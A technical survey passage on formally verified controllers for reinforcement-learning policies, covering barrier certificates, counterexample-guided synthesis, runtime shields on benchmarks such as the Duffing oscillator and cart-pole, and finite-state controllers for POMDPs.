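There remains the "for all". To prove that a polynomial is never negative is NP-hard in general. But a polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials obviously cannot be negative, and a solver can test for that efficiently. For example,

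x² + 2xy + 2y² = (x + y)² + y²

The solver writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of simple terms (here x and y) and Q is a square table of numbers (here with rows 1, 1 and 1, 2). The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written this way with a positive semidefinite Q, which means that zᵀQz is at least 0 whatever numbers z contains. Semidefinite programming is a standard method for finding such a Q, and it can search for the coefficients of E at the same time.

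The safety and start conditions apply only to some states, so they need one more device. If g(s) is at least 0 throughout a region, it is enough to show that E equals g times a sum of squares, plus a positive number or another sum of squares. All three conditions for the one-dimensional system then become identities that a reader can check:

- Safety: E(s) = 1 × (s² − 4) + 3, where s² − 4 is at least 0 in every unsafe state.
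- Start: −E(s) = 1 × (0.25 − s²) + 0.75, where 0.25 − s² is at least 0 in every starting state.
- Step: E(s) − E(s′) = (0.6s)².

The method requires everything to be polynomial, including the equations of motion. A pendulum's equation contains a sine, which Zhu and colleagues replace with the first terms of its Taylor series.

### What the search for a certificate can miss

A failed search does not show that the program is unsafe. There are several ways to miss a proof.

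The degree of the barrier certificate may be too low. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, proved that, under some technical conditions, every safe continuous system has a barrier certificate, but the theorem does not guarantee one of degree 4. Also, some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The classic example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

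The step condition is also stricter than it has to be. An inductive invariant only needs to keep the system inside once it is there, but the step condition requires that E never rise, even from states the system can't reach. Take a system with s′ = s³/2 and the same starting and unsafe states as before. The interval from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant, because every state in it leads to one between −0.5 and 0.5. But from s = 2 the system goes to 4, then 32, then 16,384. A polynomial that is positive in all unsafe states and at most 0 at the start must eventually grow along that sequence. So no such polynomial meets the step condition everywhere, even though the system is safe.

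Prajna and Jadbabaie accept this loss because the weaker condition, which restricts only what happens at the boundary E = 0, makes the set of certificates non-convex. One of their examples shows how large the loss can be. A system that switches a controller on and off must keep a variable within 5 of zero despite an outside disturbance. The convex search proved safety only for disturbances up to 0.005. They then alternated between fixing the certificate to solve for the multipliers of the weaker condition and fixing the multipliers to solve for the certificate. After one such step the proof covered disturbances up to 0.625, and after two it covered the required 1. This alternation can get stuck short of the best answer.

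### The counterexample loop

When no certificate turns up for the whole set of starting states, Zhu and colleagues try a smaller set. Their version of CEGIS builds a list of programs, each with its own invariant:

1. Use an SMT solver to look for a starting state s₀ that no invariant on the list covers. If there is none, stop and return the list.
2. Take all the starting states in a box around s₀. At first the box is large enough to include every starting state.
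3. Fit the sketch to the network, using runs that begin in the box.
4. Search for a certificate for the fitted program, again with the box as the set of starting states.
5. If the search fails, halve the size of the box and go back to step 3.
6. If it succeeds, add the program and its invariant to the list and go back to step 1.

The result is a program with one branch per entry. If the state is in the first invariant, the program uses the first formula; otherwise, if the state is in the second, it uses the second formula, and so on. The user never writes the conditions. The sketch describes a single formula, and the loop adds a branch whenever one formula is not enough.

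Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, in effect a damped spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. With position x, velocity y and push a, its equations are

rate of change of x = y
rate of change of y = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The oscillator starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. It is unsafe if x or y goes above 5 or below −5. The program sketch is again linear, and the invariant sketch has degree 4.

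The loop first picked the state x = −0.46, y = −0.36. It had to shrink the box before it found a program it could verify, 0.39x − 1.41y, with the certificate

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

This invariant does not cover all the starting states. At x = 2.249, y = 2, the value of E₁ is about 1,129, far above zero. The loop took this state as its counterexample and found another program, 0.88x − 2.34y, with the certificate

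E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

At the counterexample, E₂ is about −164. The two invariants together cover every starting state, so the loop ended with

```
if      E1(x, y) <= 0 then 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E2(x, y) <= 0 then 0.88x − 2.34y
```

E₁ and E₂ appear to cover different parts of the starting rectangle. E₁ is negative at the two left corners, where x = −2.5, and E₂ is negative at the two right corners.

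### Why the branches are safe together

A program that switches between two safe controllers can still be unsafe, because each controller's safety proof holds only if that controller keeps running. Bastani and colleagues' stability proof for cart-pole has this gap. Here, the synthesized program closes the gap by using the invariants as its branch conditions.

When the oscillator is in a state with E₁ ≤ 0, the program uses 0.39x − 1.41y. The step condition for E₁ ensures that E₁ does not rise, so the next state also has E₁ ≤ 0. If instead E₁ > 0 and E₂ ≤ 0, the program uses 0.88x − 2.34y, and the next state has E₂ ≤ 0. In both cases the next state lies in at least one of the invariants. Neither invariant contains an unsafe state and together they contain every starting state, so their union meets all three requirements for an inductive invariant. The program can switch only from a later branch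 to an earlier one. Once E₁ ≤ 0 it stays that way, so the oscillator's program switches at most once.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the certificates. At the corner x = −2.5, y = −2, the printed E₁ is −1.2, and E₂ does not cover that corner. Rounding the leading coefficient to 20.9 alone could have changed this value by nearly 2. Semidefinite solvers also work with rounded numbers, and *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) warns that their errors can produce a wrong certificate. Its remedy is to check the result symbolically. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* instead refines the numerical answer into one with rational coefficients that meets the conditions exactly.

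The printed certificates also fail the stated safety condition far from the origin. The unsafe set is unbounded, since it includes everything beyond 5. At x = 0, y = 150, deep inside that set, E₂ is about −104,000 when it should be positive. This does no harm in practice, because the oscillator cannot jump there from inside the safe rectangle in one short time step. Unbounded regions are generally awkward for sum-of-squares methods. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) gives what it describes as the first sum-of-squares conditions for such regions that miss no polynomial certificate.

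### A counterexample that may not be a failure

In Sketch, a counterexample proves that the candidate is wrong, so the loop discards it. In Zhu and colleagues' loop, a counterexample is a starting state that the proofs so far do not cover. The verifier is incomplete, so it often cannot determine whether the program would be unsafe from that state. The loop therefore keeps the program it has and adds another for the uncovered state.

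The Duffing counterexample turns out not to be a failure. With the push 0.39x − 1.41y, the velocity changes at the rate −0.61x − x³ − 2.01y. Consider the energy

V = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4

Its rate of change is −2.01y², so it never increases. At x = 2.249, y = 2, it is 9.94, so the velocity can never exceed √(2 × 9.94) = 4.46, and the position can never exceed 2.39. Both are within the limit of 5, so, at least in continuous time, the first controller would have been safe from the "counterexample" too. The same argument with a = 0 shows that the oscillator would also have been safe with no controller. The second branch was needed to complete the proof but may not have been needed for safety.

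Such a false alarm adds an extra branch but doesn't make the program unsafe. If the loop ends and each branch has a correct certificate, every starting state lies in some invariant, so the program is safe in the model. The method is therefore sound, but the loop may never end.

This can happen when the sketch is too weak. In the earlier example, s′ = s + 0.1(s + a), suppose the sketch allows only a constant push, a = θ. For any single starting state s₀, the push −s₀ keeps the system exactly where it is. From any other state nearby, the distance to s₀ grows by 10% per step until the system becomes unsafe. Every box of positive width contains such states, so the proof fails for every box and the loop keeps halving forever. No finite list of programs covers an interval, even though each starting state has a safe one. Zhu and colleagues note that if even a very small box yields no safe program,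 the sketch is probably not expressive enough, or the network itself may be unsafe from that state. The user then has to interrupt the loop and write a richer sketch.

Sketch's loop always ends, but its guarantees often hold only up to a bound. The method of Zhu and colleagues covers infinitely many starting states over unlimited time, though it may not find an answer.

### Choosing the degree of the invariant

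The user's main decision about the proof is the degree of E. A higher degree allows more complicated shapes, so the solver can fit the invariant more closely around the states that are actually safe, but it also adds unknown coefficients. With two state variables, a polynomial of degree 2 has 6 coefficients, one of degree 4 has 15 and one of degree 8 has 45. With 15 variables, the numbers are 136, 3,876 and 490,314.

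Zhu and colleagues tried all three degrees on the pendulum, a self-driving car and a platoon of eight cars, with two hours to find an invariant. They then let the network control each system, with the program as a shield that takes over when the network's action would leave the invariant. The table gives the number of times the shield intervened:

| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
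| Pendulum | no invariant found | 40,542 | 30,787 |
| Self-driving car | no invariant found | 128,851 | 123,671 |
| Eight-car platoon | 43,952 | 37,990 | no invariant found |

A polynomial of degree 2 was too simple for the two smaller systems. It can describe little more than an ellipse, and apparently no ellipse containing the starting states was an invariant. Degree 2 was enough for the platoon, which has by far the most variables. For the platoon, degree 4 took about three times as long to verify, and degree 8 timed out.

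Where two degrees both worked, the higher one led to fewer interventions, as expected if its invariant restricts the network less. Interventions fell by about a quarter for the pendulum but only 4% for the car. The higher degree also slowed the shield, which has to evaluate the polynomial at every time step. For the car, the extra running time rose from about 7% to 27%, which is hard to justify for 4% fewer interventions. Three systems are too few for a general rule, but degree 4 looks like a reasonable first choice for a small system and degree 2 for a large one.

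### Whether the search needs a network

Zhu and colleagues keep the neural network, even though a provably safe linear program could be trained directly, because a linear program is too limited to match the network's performance. In their design, the network controls the system and the program only keeps it safe. The program still imitates the network because a program that acts like the network should have an invariant that suits the network's behaviour, and so should seldom need to interrupt it.

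That is an argument about convenience. The proof does not use the network, because the three conditions on E involve only the program and the environment model. Any other source of good linear programs would work, and later systems have used other sources.

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a system that starts from the linear-quadratic regulator. This standard calculation in control theory gives the linear controller that minimizes the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared pushes. Aegis then computes the largest set of starting states from which this controller stays safe in a linear approximation of the environment. Starting states outside that set are the counterexamples. Aegis adjusts the controller's coefficients until one controller covers all starting states, whereas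 the 2019 loop would add a branch. Shi and colleagues report that Aegis takes a third of the time of the older tool.

The worked example is the pendulum with the 30° limits. The paper reports that the regulator's controller failed to cover the corner where the angle is 20° and the angular velocity is 20° per second, and that small changes to both coefficients fixed this. Under the paper's equations, however, the final controller still fails from that corner. It barely changes the angle at first, so the angular velocity climbs past 30° per second in about half a second. Either the equations or the coefficients must contain an error, so the speed comparison is better evidence for Aegis than this example.

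Xiong and Jagannathan, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, later took a less favourable view of imitation. Their *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that copying a network works well only when the network's objectives are consistent with safety. Copying a network with more complicated objectives often yields no linear program that can pass verification. They too start from the linear-quadratic regulator, and randomly vary its costs and the model to get ten controllers. A search then chooses which one to use in each time interval.

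Xiong and Jagannathan ran the 2019 tool on 20 benchmarks with linear dynamics and random noise, and it found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of them. Their own method handled all 20, and in further tests it verified a system with 896 state variables in about 50 minutes on average. However, their method accepts only linear models, which may approximate nonlinear ones, and its general guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, 500 or 1,000 in these tests. The 2019 tool's barrier certificates cover unlimited time and apply to any system with polynomial equations.

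## Using the proved program to guard the neural network

Zhu and colleagues prove that their program is safe, but the controller they want to run is the network. The proof does not apply to the network, because its step condition concerns only the program's actions, and the network may choose a different action in any state. Even if the program imitates the network closely in simulation, the two may differ in states that the simulation did not reach.

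The one-dimensional system from the last section shows how a network can reach an unsafe state even when a program has been proved safe. The system's next state is s + 0.1(s + a), and it is unsafe when |s| reaches 2. Under the program a = −3s, it never leaves the interval from −1 to 1. But if a network has brought it to s = 0.9 and keeps choosing a = +2, the next four states are 1.19, 1.51, 1.86 and 2.25, and the last is unsafe. The proof is still correct, but it applies only when the program chooses the actions.

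### How the shield works

A shield is a runtime check that replaces the network's action when that action is not known to be safe. At every time step, it does the following:

1. Take the network's proposed action and use the environment model to predict the next state.
2. If the predicted state lies in the program's invariant, carry out the network's action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

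At s = 0.9, the network's push of +2 would lead to 0.9 + 0.1(0.9 + 2) = 1.19, which is outside the invariant. The shield therefore uses the program's push of −3 × 0.9 = −2.7, which leads to 0.9 + 0.1(0.9 − 2.7) = 0.72.

A short induction proves that the shielded system is safe in the model. The system starts inside the invariant, because the invariant contains every starting state. If it is inside at one step, it is also inside at the next. The shield accepts the network's action only after checking that the next state is inside, and otherwise uses the program's action, which keeps the system inside by the step condition. The system therefore never leaves the invariant, which contains no unsafe states.

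This argument holds for any network, even one that chooses its pushes at random, as long as the model predicts the next state correctly. If the model includes a bounded disturbance, such as wind, the shield has to check every next state that the disturbance allows.

When the program has several branches, the guard works the same way but keeps the system inside the union of the branches' invariants. The network can move the system back and forth between these invariants, which the program alone would not do. This is harmless because every state in the union has a branch that is proved safe from that state.

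The shield can be stricter than necessary. It blocks a move to 1.19 because the proof covers only states inside the invariant, even though 1.19 is not unsafe and the program would bring the system back to 0.952 from there. The shield may also need to override the network more than once in a row. If the network keeps choosing +2, the shield allows the move from 0.72 to 0.992, then overrides the next two actions, which brings the system to 0.794 and then 0.635.

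### From finite games to continuous states

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, adapting an earlier idea of Bloem's for other software that runs continuously. The method needs a finite model of the environment. It treats control as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks any outcome the model allows. Solving this game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then forbids any action that could lead out of this region.

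One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in its new position for three seconds after each switch. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds at the maximum inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The whole game has 602 states.

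A shield can act before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, correcting its choice if necessary, as Zhu and colleagues' shield does. For both placements, Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if the environment could then force a violation within the finite model. Zhu and colleagues have no such result because their invariant is usually not the largest safe region.

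The finite method becomes impractical when the state has many continuous variables. Dividing each of 18 variables into 100 intervals gives 10³⁶ cells. Larger cells reduce the count but group together states that behave differently, so the solver may find no safe strategy. Zhu and colleagues report that automatic tools for building such finite models often take hours on simple systems with four variables, and that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, an established way to compute safe regions for continuous systems, was limited to about five. A polynomial inequality covers infinitely many states at once, and the shield only has to evaluate it at the predicted state.

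*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) adds limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to finite shields. A car one metre from a wall is safe if it is parked but not if it is moving fast, so the shield needs more than the car's current position. It can calculate speed from the last two positions, acceleration from the last three and jerk from the last four. One of these is the candidate next position, so a shield that limits jerk needs to remember only three, and Cano and colleagues prove that this is the minimum. For a road with 100 positions, this reduces the number of full-length histories from 100 million to one million. The method still requires a grid.

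### Results on fifteen control systems

Zhu and colleagues tested their shield on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 variables. They ran each system 1,000 times, with each run lasting 5,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. Synthesis took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes and produced programs with one to four branches.

On seven systems, including a satellite, a suspension and the cooling of a data centre, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. These tests show what a shield costs but not whether it helps. On the other eight, the networks failed 805 times in 8,000 runs, and the shield prevented every failure:

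| System | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
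| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield rarely intervened in the five million decisions made for each system. Even on cart-pole, it overrode only about one in 2,800. Across all 15 systems, it added between 2% and 21% to the running time.

The last two columns give the average number of steps each system needed to settle into a steady state. Zhu and colleagues keep the network because the program alone was slower on all 15 systems. The difference was often small on the simplest systems (12.2 steps against 11.9 for an electric motor), but the self-driving car took three and a half times as long with the program alone.

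The specification also affects how often the shield intervenes. With the pendulum's original limit of 90°, the shield never intervened. With limits of 30° and 30° per second, the network alone failed in 41 of 1,000 runs, and the shield prevented all 41 failures with 414 interventions. The pendulum in the table has a limit of 23° and needed a program with three branches.

The main tests used invariants of degree 4, but their intervention counts for the pendulum, the self-driving car and the eight-car platoon are much lower than the degree 4 counts in the comparison of invariant degrees. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the counts are best compared within a single set of tests.

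### When the network needs constant correction

The filtered oscillator was the hardest case. It has a two-variable oscillator that switches between modes and a 16-variable filter that smooths the oscillator's signal. The filter's output must stay below a threshold. The network alone failed 371 times, often moving back and forth across the boundary. The shield intervened about 94 times per run.

Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision. The other 26%, or about 24,000, were unnecessary. They attribute these to the large penalty for unsafe states used when fitting the program, which made it favour safety over imitating the network. On the eight-car platoon, every intervention was justified. The network often repeated its mistake straight after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times before the cars reached a state the network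 could handle.

The paper attributes the oscillator's 21% extra running time to the number of interventions. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the shield intervened at fewer than 2% of the steps. The shield has to evaluate its polynomial at every step, whether or not it intervenes, and a polynomial of degree 4 in 18 variables can have up to 7,315 terms. The eight-car platoon's polynomial is almost as large, but the platoon's neural network is much bigger, so the shield adds a smaller percentage to the running time.

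### A new shield for a changed environment

If the environment changes after training, the old invariant may no longer be valid. As with the pendulum's tighter limits, Zhu and colleagues then synthesize a new shield for the existing network. They tested this with larger networks, each of which had taken at least 25 minutes to train:

| Change | Failures without shield | Time to make new shield | Interventions |
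|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 |
| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 |
| Self-driving car: added obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 |

The new shields took 4 to 10 minutes to make and prevented all the failures. Training a network took only a few times as long, so the time saved is useful but not enormous. A new shield makes an old network safe in the new environment but does not train it for the new task. In the last test, the network had never learned to avoid the obstacle, so the program had to intervene about 108 times per run.

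Someone also has to notice the change and supply the new equations. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) avoids repeating the synthesis by proving safety once for a family of environments. The proof contains bounds on the unknown quantities, and the controller tightens these bounds as it gathers observations. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) instead adjusts a safety margin while the system runs, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

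### Shielding during training

Zhu and colleagues add the shield after training, so the network can fail any number of times while it learns. These failures are harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning in the real world could break something. A shield can also operate during training, as Alshiekh and colleagues' does, but a shield that never changes may keep the learner away from good policies that are also safe.

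Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, improve the shield as the network learns. Their system, Revel, uses a policy of the form

h(s) = f(s) if every possible next state lies in φ, and g(s) otherwise

where f is the network, g is a program made of linear pieces, and φ is an inductive invariant for g. "Every possible next state" comes from a worst-case model of the environment, which gives a set of outcomes for each action. Revel starts with a handwritten g that has a proof of safety, then repeats three steps:

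- Lift: train a network f to imitate the current program g.
- Update: improve f by ordinary reinforcement learning, with g and φ as its shield.
- Project: find a new program that imitates the combined policy h, together with an invariant that proves it safe.

Revel is the PROPEL method of Verma and colleagues with a proof added to the projection step. Every policy during training is safe in the worst-case model, because the update step changes only the network and the safety argument does not depend on the network. Revel therefore never has to verify a network. The best network verifiers that Anderson and colleagues tried could not verify any network from their tests within half an hour.

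The projection step improves the program by splitting one of its regions in two and fitting a new linear controller to each half. To keep each controller safe, it finds a range of coefficients around the current ones and proves that every controller in the range is safe. It then moves the coefficients towards a closer imitation, but no further than the edge of the range. In the one-dimensional system, the controller a = −ks is safe for any k from 1 to 21. If the current k is 3 and the solver has proved the range from 2 to 4 safe, a step towards 5 stops at 4. The next range is centred on 4, so k can reach 5 on the following step without a single large proof about all possible controllers.

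Anderson and colleagues compared Revel on ten control tasks with two standard learning methods: DDPG with a penalty for unsafe states, and constrained policy optimization, which is designed to keep the expected number of violations low. Each of these methods violated the safety requirement during training on eight tasks. On the pendulum, DDPG averaged 92 violations per training run and constrained policy optimization averaged 9,906. Revel matched or beat DDPG's performance on seven tasks, so safety did not usually reduce reward.

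In tests, Revel did better on four tasks when its shield was updated than when the shield stayed fixed, and by a wide margin on two of them. In one task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible. The fixed shield made the following car slow down early. With the updated shield, it closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing.

The drawback is the computing time needed to make new shields, which averaged 87% of the total on eight of the ten tasks. In one driving task, the shield updates took seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for the network updates. The researchers also had to write each worst-case model by hand, and the safety requirements in the experiments covered only a limited time.

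Anderson and colleagues also bound how far the average cost of Revel's programs can exceed that of the best program. The bound is PROPEL's plus a term that grows with the probability that the shield intervenes. When the program acts instead of the network, the network learns nothing about its own choice from the outcome. The bound relies on the same convexity assumption as PROPEL's.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds its shield from data. During learning, it uses one batch of data to propose a larger safe set and a separate batch to certify it. The shield uses only certified sets, and their guarantee is probabilistic.

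### Shields that simulate a recovery

The strongest recent results for continuous control come from shields that let the system leave the invariant as long as it can return. In the one-dimensional system, such a shield would accept the network's push of +2 at s = 0.9. The next state would be 1.19, from which the program could bring the system back to the interval from −1 to 1 in one step without passing through an unsafe state.

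In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) take this idea furthest. They prove safety only for a small region around a resting state, where a linear controller keeps the system in place. Outside that region, the backup policy is a second neural network, trained with reinforcement learning to reach the region quickly and safely. At every time step, the shield simulates the backup policy from the current state for a fixed length of time. The state counts as recoverable if the simulation reaches the region without entering an unsafe state.

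The recoverable states form an implicit inductive invariant. One step of the backup policy from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, because the rest of the path ends in the small region, where the linear controller takes over. The backup network needs no separate proof, because if it steers badly from some state, the simulation fails and that state does not count as recoverable.

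When the main network's action breaks the safety constraints, this shield replaces it with the nearest action that meets them. This can change the action much less than switching to another controller would. In the one-dimensional system, reducing the push from +2 to +0.1 would be enough to keep the next state at 1, whereas Zhu and colleagues' shield switches to −2.7.

The main test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop and flip over while staying below 3 metres, although the top of the loop was at 3.5. The table gives results from ten training runs per method and 1,000 test episodes for each:

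| Method | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Same shield, handwritten backup policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Handwritten barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty for unsafe states, no shield | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

Model predictive shielding is an earlier method that also simulates a recovery. The network trained with a large penalty came close to perfect safety, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres, but it had no safety guarantee. The learned backup policy more than halved the error of the handwritten one because it could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60%.

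Yun and colleagues also measured the benefit of training the main network with the shield in place. Adding the shield only after training still made every episode safe, but the tracking error was 41% to 45% higher than when the network was trained with it. A network trained with the shield was never safe when run without it, because it had learned to rely on the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training.

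These results are hard to compare with those of 2019 because the tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues handled up to 18 variables, but their method needs polynomial equations and an explicit invariant for the whole region of operation. Yun and colleagues need an explicit proof only near the resting state, and their shield handles a fast, strongly nonlinear manoeuvre, taking 0.62 milliseconds per decision. Both methods assume known equations of motion. The newer proof also assumes that the shield enforces its constraints along the entire simulated recovery, but the software checks only a finite number of points.

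*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reduces the shield's work in another way, by verifying part of the learned policy itself. The policy acts freely in states where the proof succeeds, and the shield operates only in the others. The paper reports no violations and few overrides in its navigation tests. The indoor task had a smaller verified region than the outdoor one but fewer overrides, because overrides also depend on how often the robot enters the unverified region and what it tries to do there.

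A shield can also be safe but of little use. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, applied a recovery shield with a learned dynamics model to ten tasks. By the end of training, there were no violations on any task, though some had occurred early on, before the model was accurate. One task was a one-legged robot with 11 state variables that earns points for staying upright and for hopping forward. The shield's linear backup controller could recover from so few states that the shield overrode the network at every step. The robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 1,000, all from the bonus for staying upright.

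## Finite-state controllers for partly observed random systems

The shields and barrier certificates described so far assume that the controller can read the whole state. A robot's camera may show that it is in a corridor without showing which one, and its wheels may slip. Designers often cannot rule out failure under these conditions, so the specification sets a bound on a probability, such as reaching the exit with probability at least 0.7. If the model has finitely many states, a computer can calculate this probability for any given controller, and this calculation replaces the safety proof.

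### A maze with identical-looking cells

The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is a Markov decision process with a finite set of observations and a function O that gives the observation for each state. The controller receives O(s) but not s. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, use a small maze as their example:

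```
0   1   2   3   4
5       6       7
8       T       9
```

The robot starts in a random cell and has to reach T. It cannot tell cell 1 from cell 3, cell 8 from cell 9, or cells 5, 6 and 7 from one another. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

A controller without memory cannot solve this maze, because it always makes the same move in cells 1 and 3. If that move is "right", a robot that starts in cell 3 moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever.

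A finite-state controller adds a small memory. It has a finite set of memory values, called nodes, and two tables. If the memory is n and the observation is z, the controller takes the action γ(n, z) and changes its memory to δ(n, z). Two nodes, 0 and 1, are enough here. Each entry below gives the move and the next node, and the robot starts at node 0:

| Observation | Node 0 | Node 1 |
|---|---|---|
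| Cell 0 | right, 0 | never occurs |
| Cell 1 or 3 | right, 0 | left, 1 |
| Cell 2 | down, 1 | down, 1 |
| Cell 4 | left, 1 | left, 1 |
| Cell 5, 6 or 7 | up, 0 | down, 1 |
| Cell 8 or 9 | up, 0 | never occurs |

The memory changes to 1 when the robot reaches cell 2 or cell 4, which it can recognize. A robot that starts in cell 3 still goes right first, but it returns from cell 4 with its memory at 1 and keeps going left.

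The maze and the controller together form a Markov chain, a random system with no choices left to make. Its states are pairs (s, n), and the expected number of steps to T satisfies one linear equation per pair:

V(s, n) = 1 + Σ P(s, γ(n, z), s′) V(s′, δ(n, z)), summed over every next state s′, with z = O(s)

In this maze, each successful move takes 1/0.9 steps on average. The robot needs 4.3 successful moves, averaged over the ten starting cells, so the expected number of steps is about 4.8. (The paper gives 7.17, which is 4.3/0.6. That would be right if moves failed with probability 0.4 instead of the stated 0.1.)

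### The blank table as a sketch

PAYNT, a synthesis tool from the same group, treats the blank table as a sketch in which each entry is a hole for an action and a next node. Two nodes and six observations give 12 holes with eight possible values each, so there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible controllers. Each controller yields a Markov chain, so the sketch represents a finite family of Markov chains.

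A probabilistic model checker, such as Storm or PRISM, can evaluate any member of the family by solving its linear equations. It serves as the verifier in CEGIS, but returns a probability or an expected cost. Evaluating 69 billion chains one at a time would take far too long, so PAYNT needs ways to rule out many controllers with one calculation.

### Ruling out many candidates at once

In an invented example, a robot has to pass through two doorways in a row. Both openings are on the left in half of all buildings and on the right in the other half, but the robot's camera cannot show which. Aiming at the correct side always works, aiming at the wrong side works with probability 0.2, and aiming at the middle works with probability 0.9. A miss ends the run. A controller without memory has two holes, its aim at each doorway. Each hole has three possible values, so there are nine candidates. The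 specification requires the robot to pass through both doorways with probability at least 0.7.

One way to discard candidates is to calculate a bound from a relaxed model, an approach that PAYNT takes from *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (2019). In the relaxed model, the controller may act differently in states that it cannot really tell apart. Every candidate is still allowed, so none can do better than the relaxed model's best policy. That policy is easy to compute, because the relaxed model is an ordinary Markov decision process. The search goes as follows:

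1. Take all nine candidates. The relaxed policy aims at the correct side in every building and succeeds with probability 1, so the bound rules out nothing. But the policy has used both "left" and "right" for the same hole, which no real candidate can do.
2. Split the family by its aim at the first doorway, giving three groups of three.
3. For the group that aims left, the bound is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, even with a perfect choice at the second doorway. This is below 0.7, so discard all three candidates. The group that aims right has the same bound, so discard it too.
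4. For the group that aims at the middle, the bound is 0.9. Split this group by its aim at the second doorway. Aiming left or right there gives 0.54, and aiming at the middle gives 0.81, which meets the specification.

This took seven calculations for nine candidates, so it saved little work. But if ten more holes with eight values each had still been open in step 3, a single bound would have ruled out over three billion candidates.

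PAYNT can also use one failing candidate to rule out others. For example, the candidate "left, then middle" fails because it succeeds with probability 0.54. A counterexample here is a part of the candidate's Markov chain that is enough to prove the failure. The first doorway is enough, because the robot misses it with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the specification allows only 0.3. PAYNT assumes the best value from the relaxed model for everything after that. The proof doesn't depend on the second hole, so all three candidates that begin with "left" must fail.

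Andriushchenko and colleagues found that adding counterexamples to the bounds did not help for most of their models. The exception was a grid with 900 states, whose relaxed model was 15 times larger than the chain of a single candidate. There, the search found no acceptable controller in 30 minutes using bounds alone, but found one in three seconds using both bounds and counterexamples.

### Adding memory where it is needed

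Nobody knows in advance how much memory a controller needs, and each extra node greatly enlarges the family. PAYNT therefore starts without memory and adds it one observation at a time. In the maze, no controller without memory reaches T from every cell. The relaxed policy goes right in cell 1 and left in cell 3, which share an observation, so PAYNT adds a second node for that observation only. This is not enough, because the policy also goes down in cell 6 but up in cells 5 and 7, which share another observation. After PAYNT adds a second node for that observation too, the search finds an optimal controller.

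When several observations have such conflicts, PAYNT estimates each observation's importance from how often the robot encounters it and how much the choice of action changes the result. Adding memory only for the important observations leaves the maze problem with eight holes instead of 12, and 17 million candidates instead of 69 billion.

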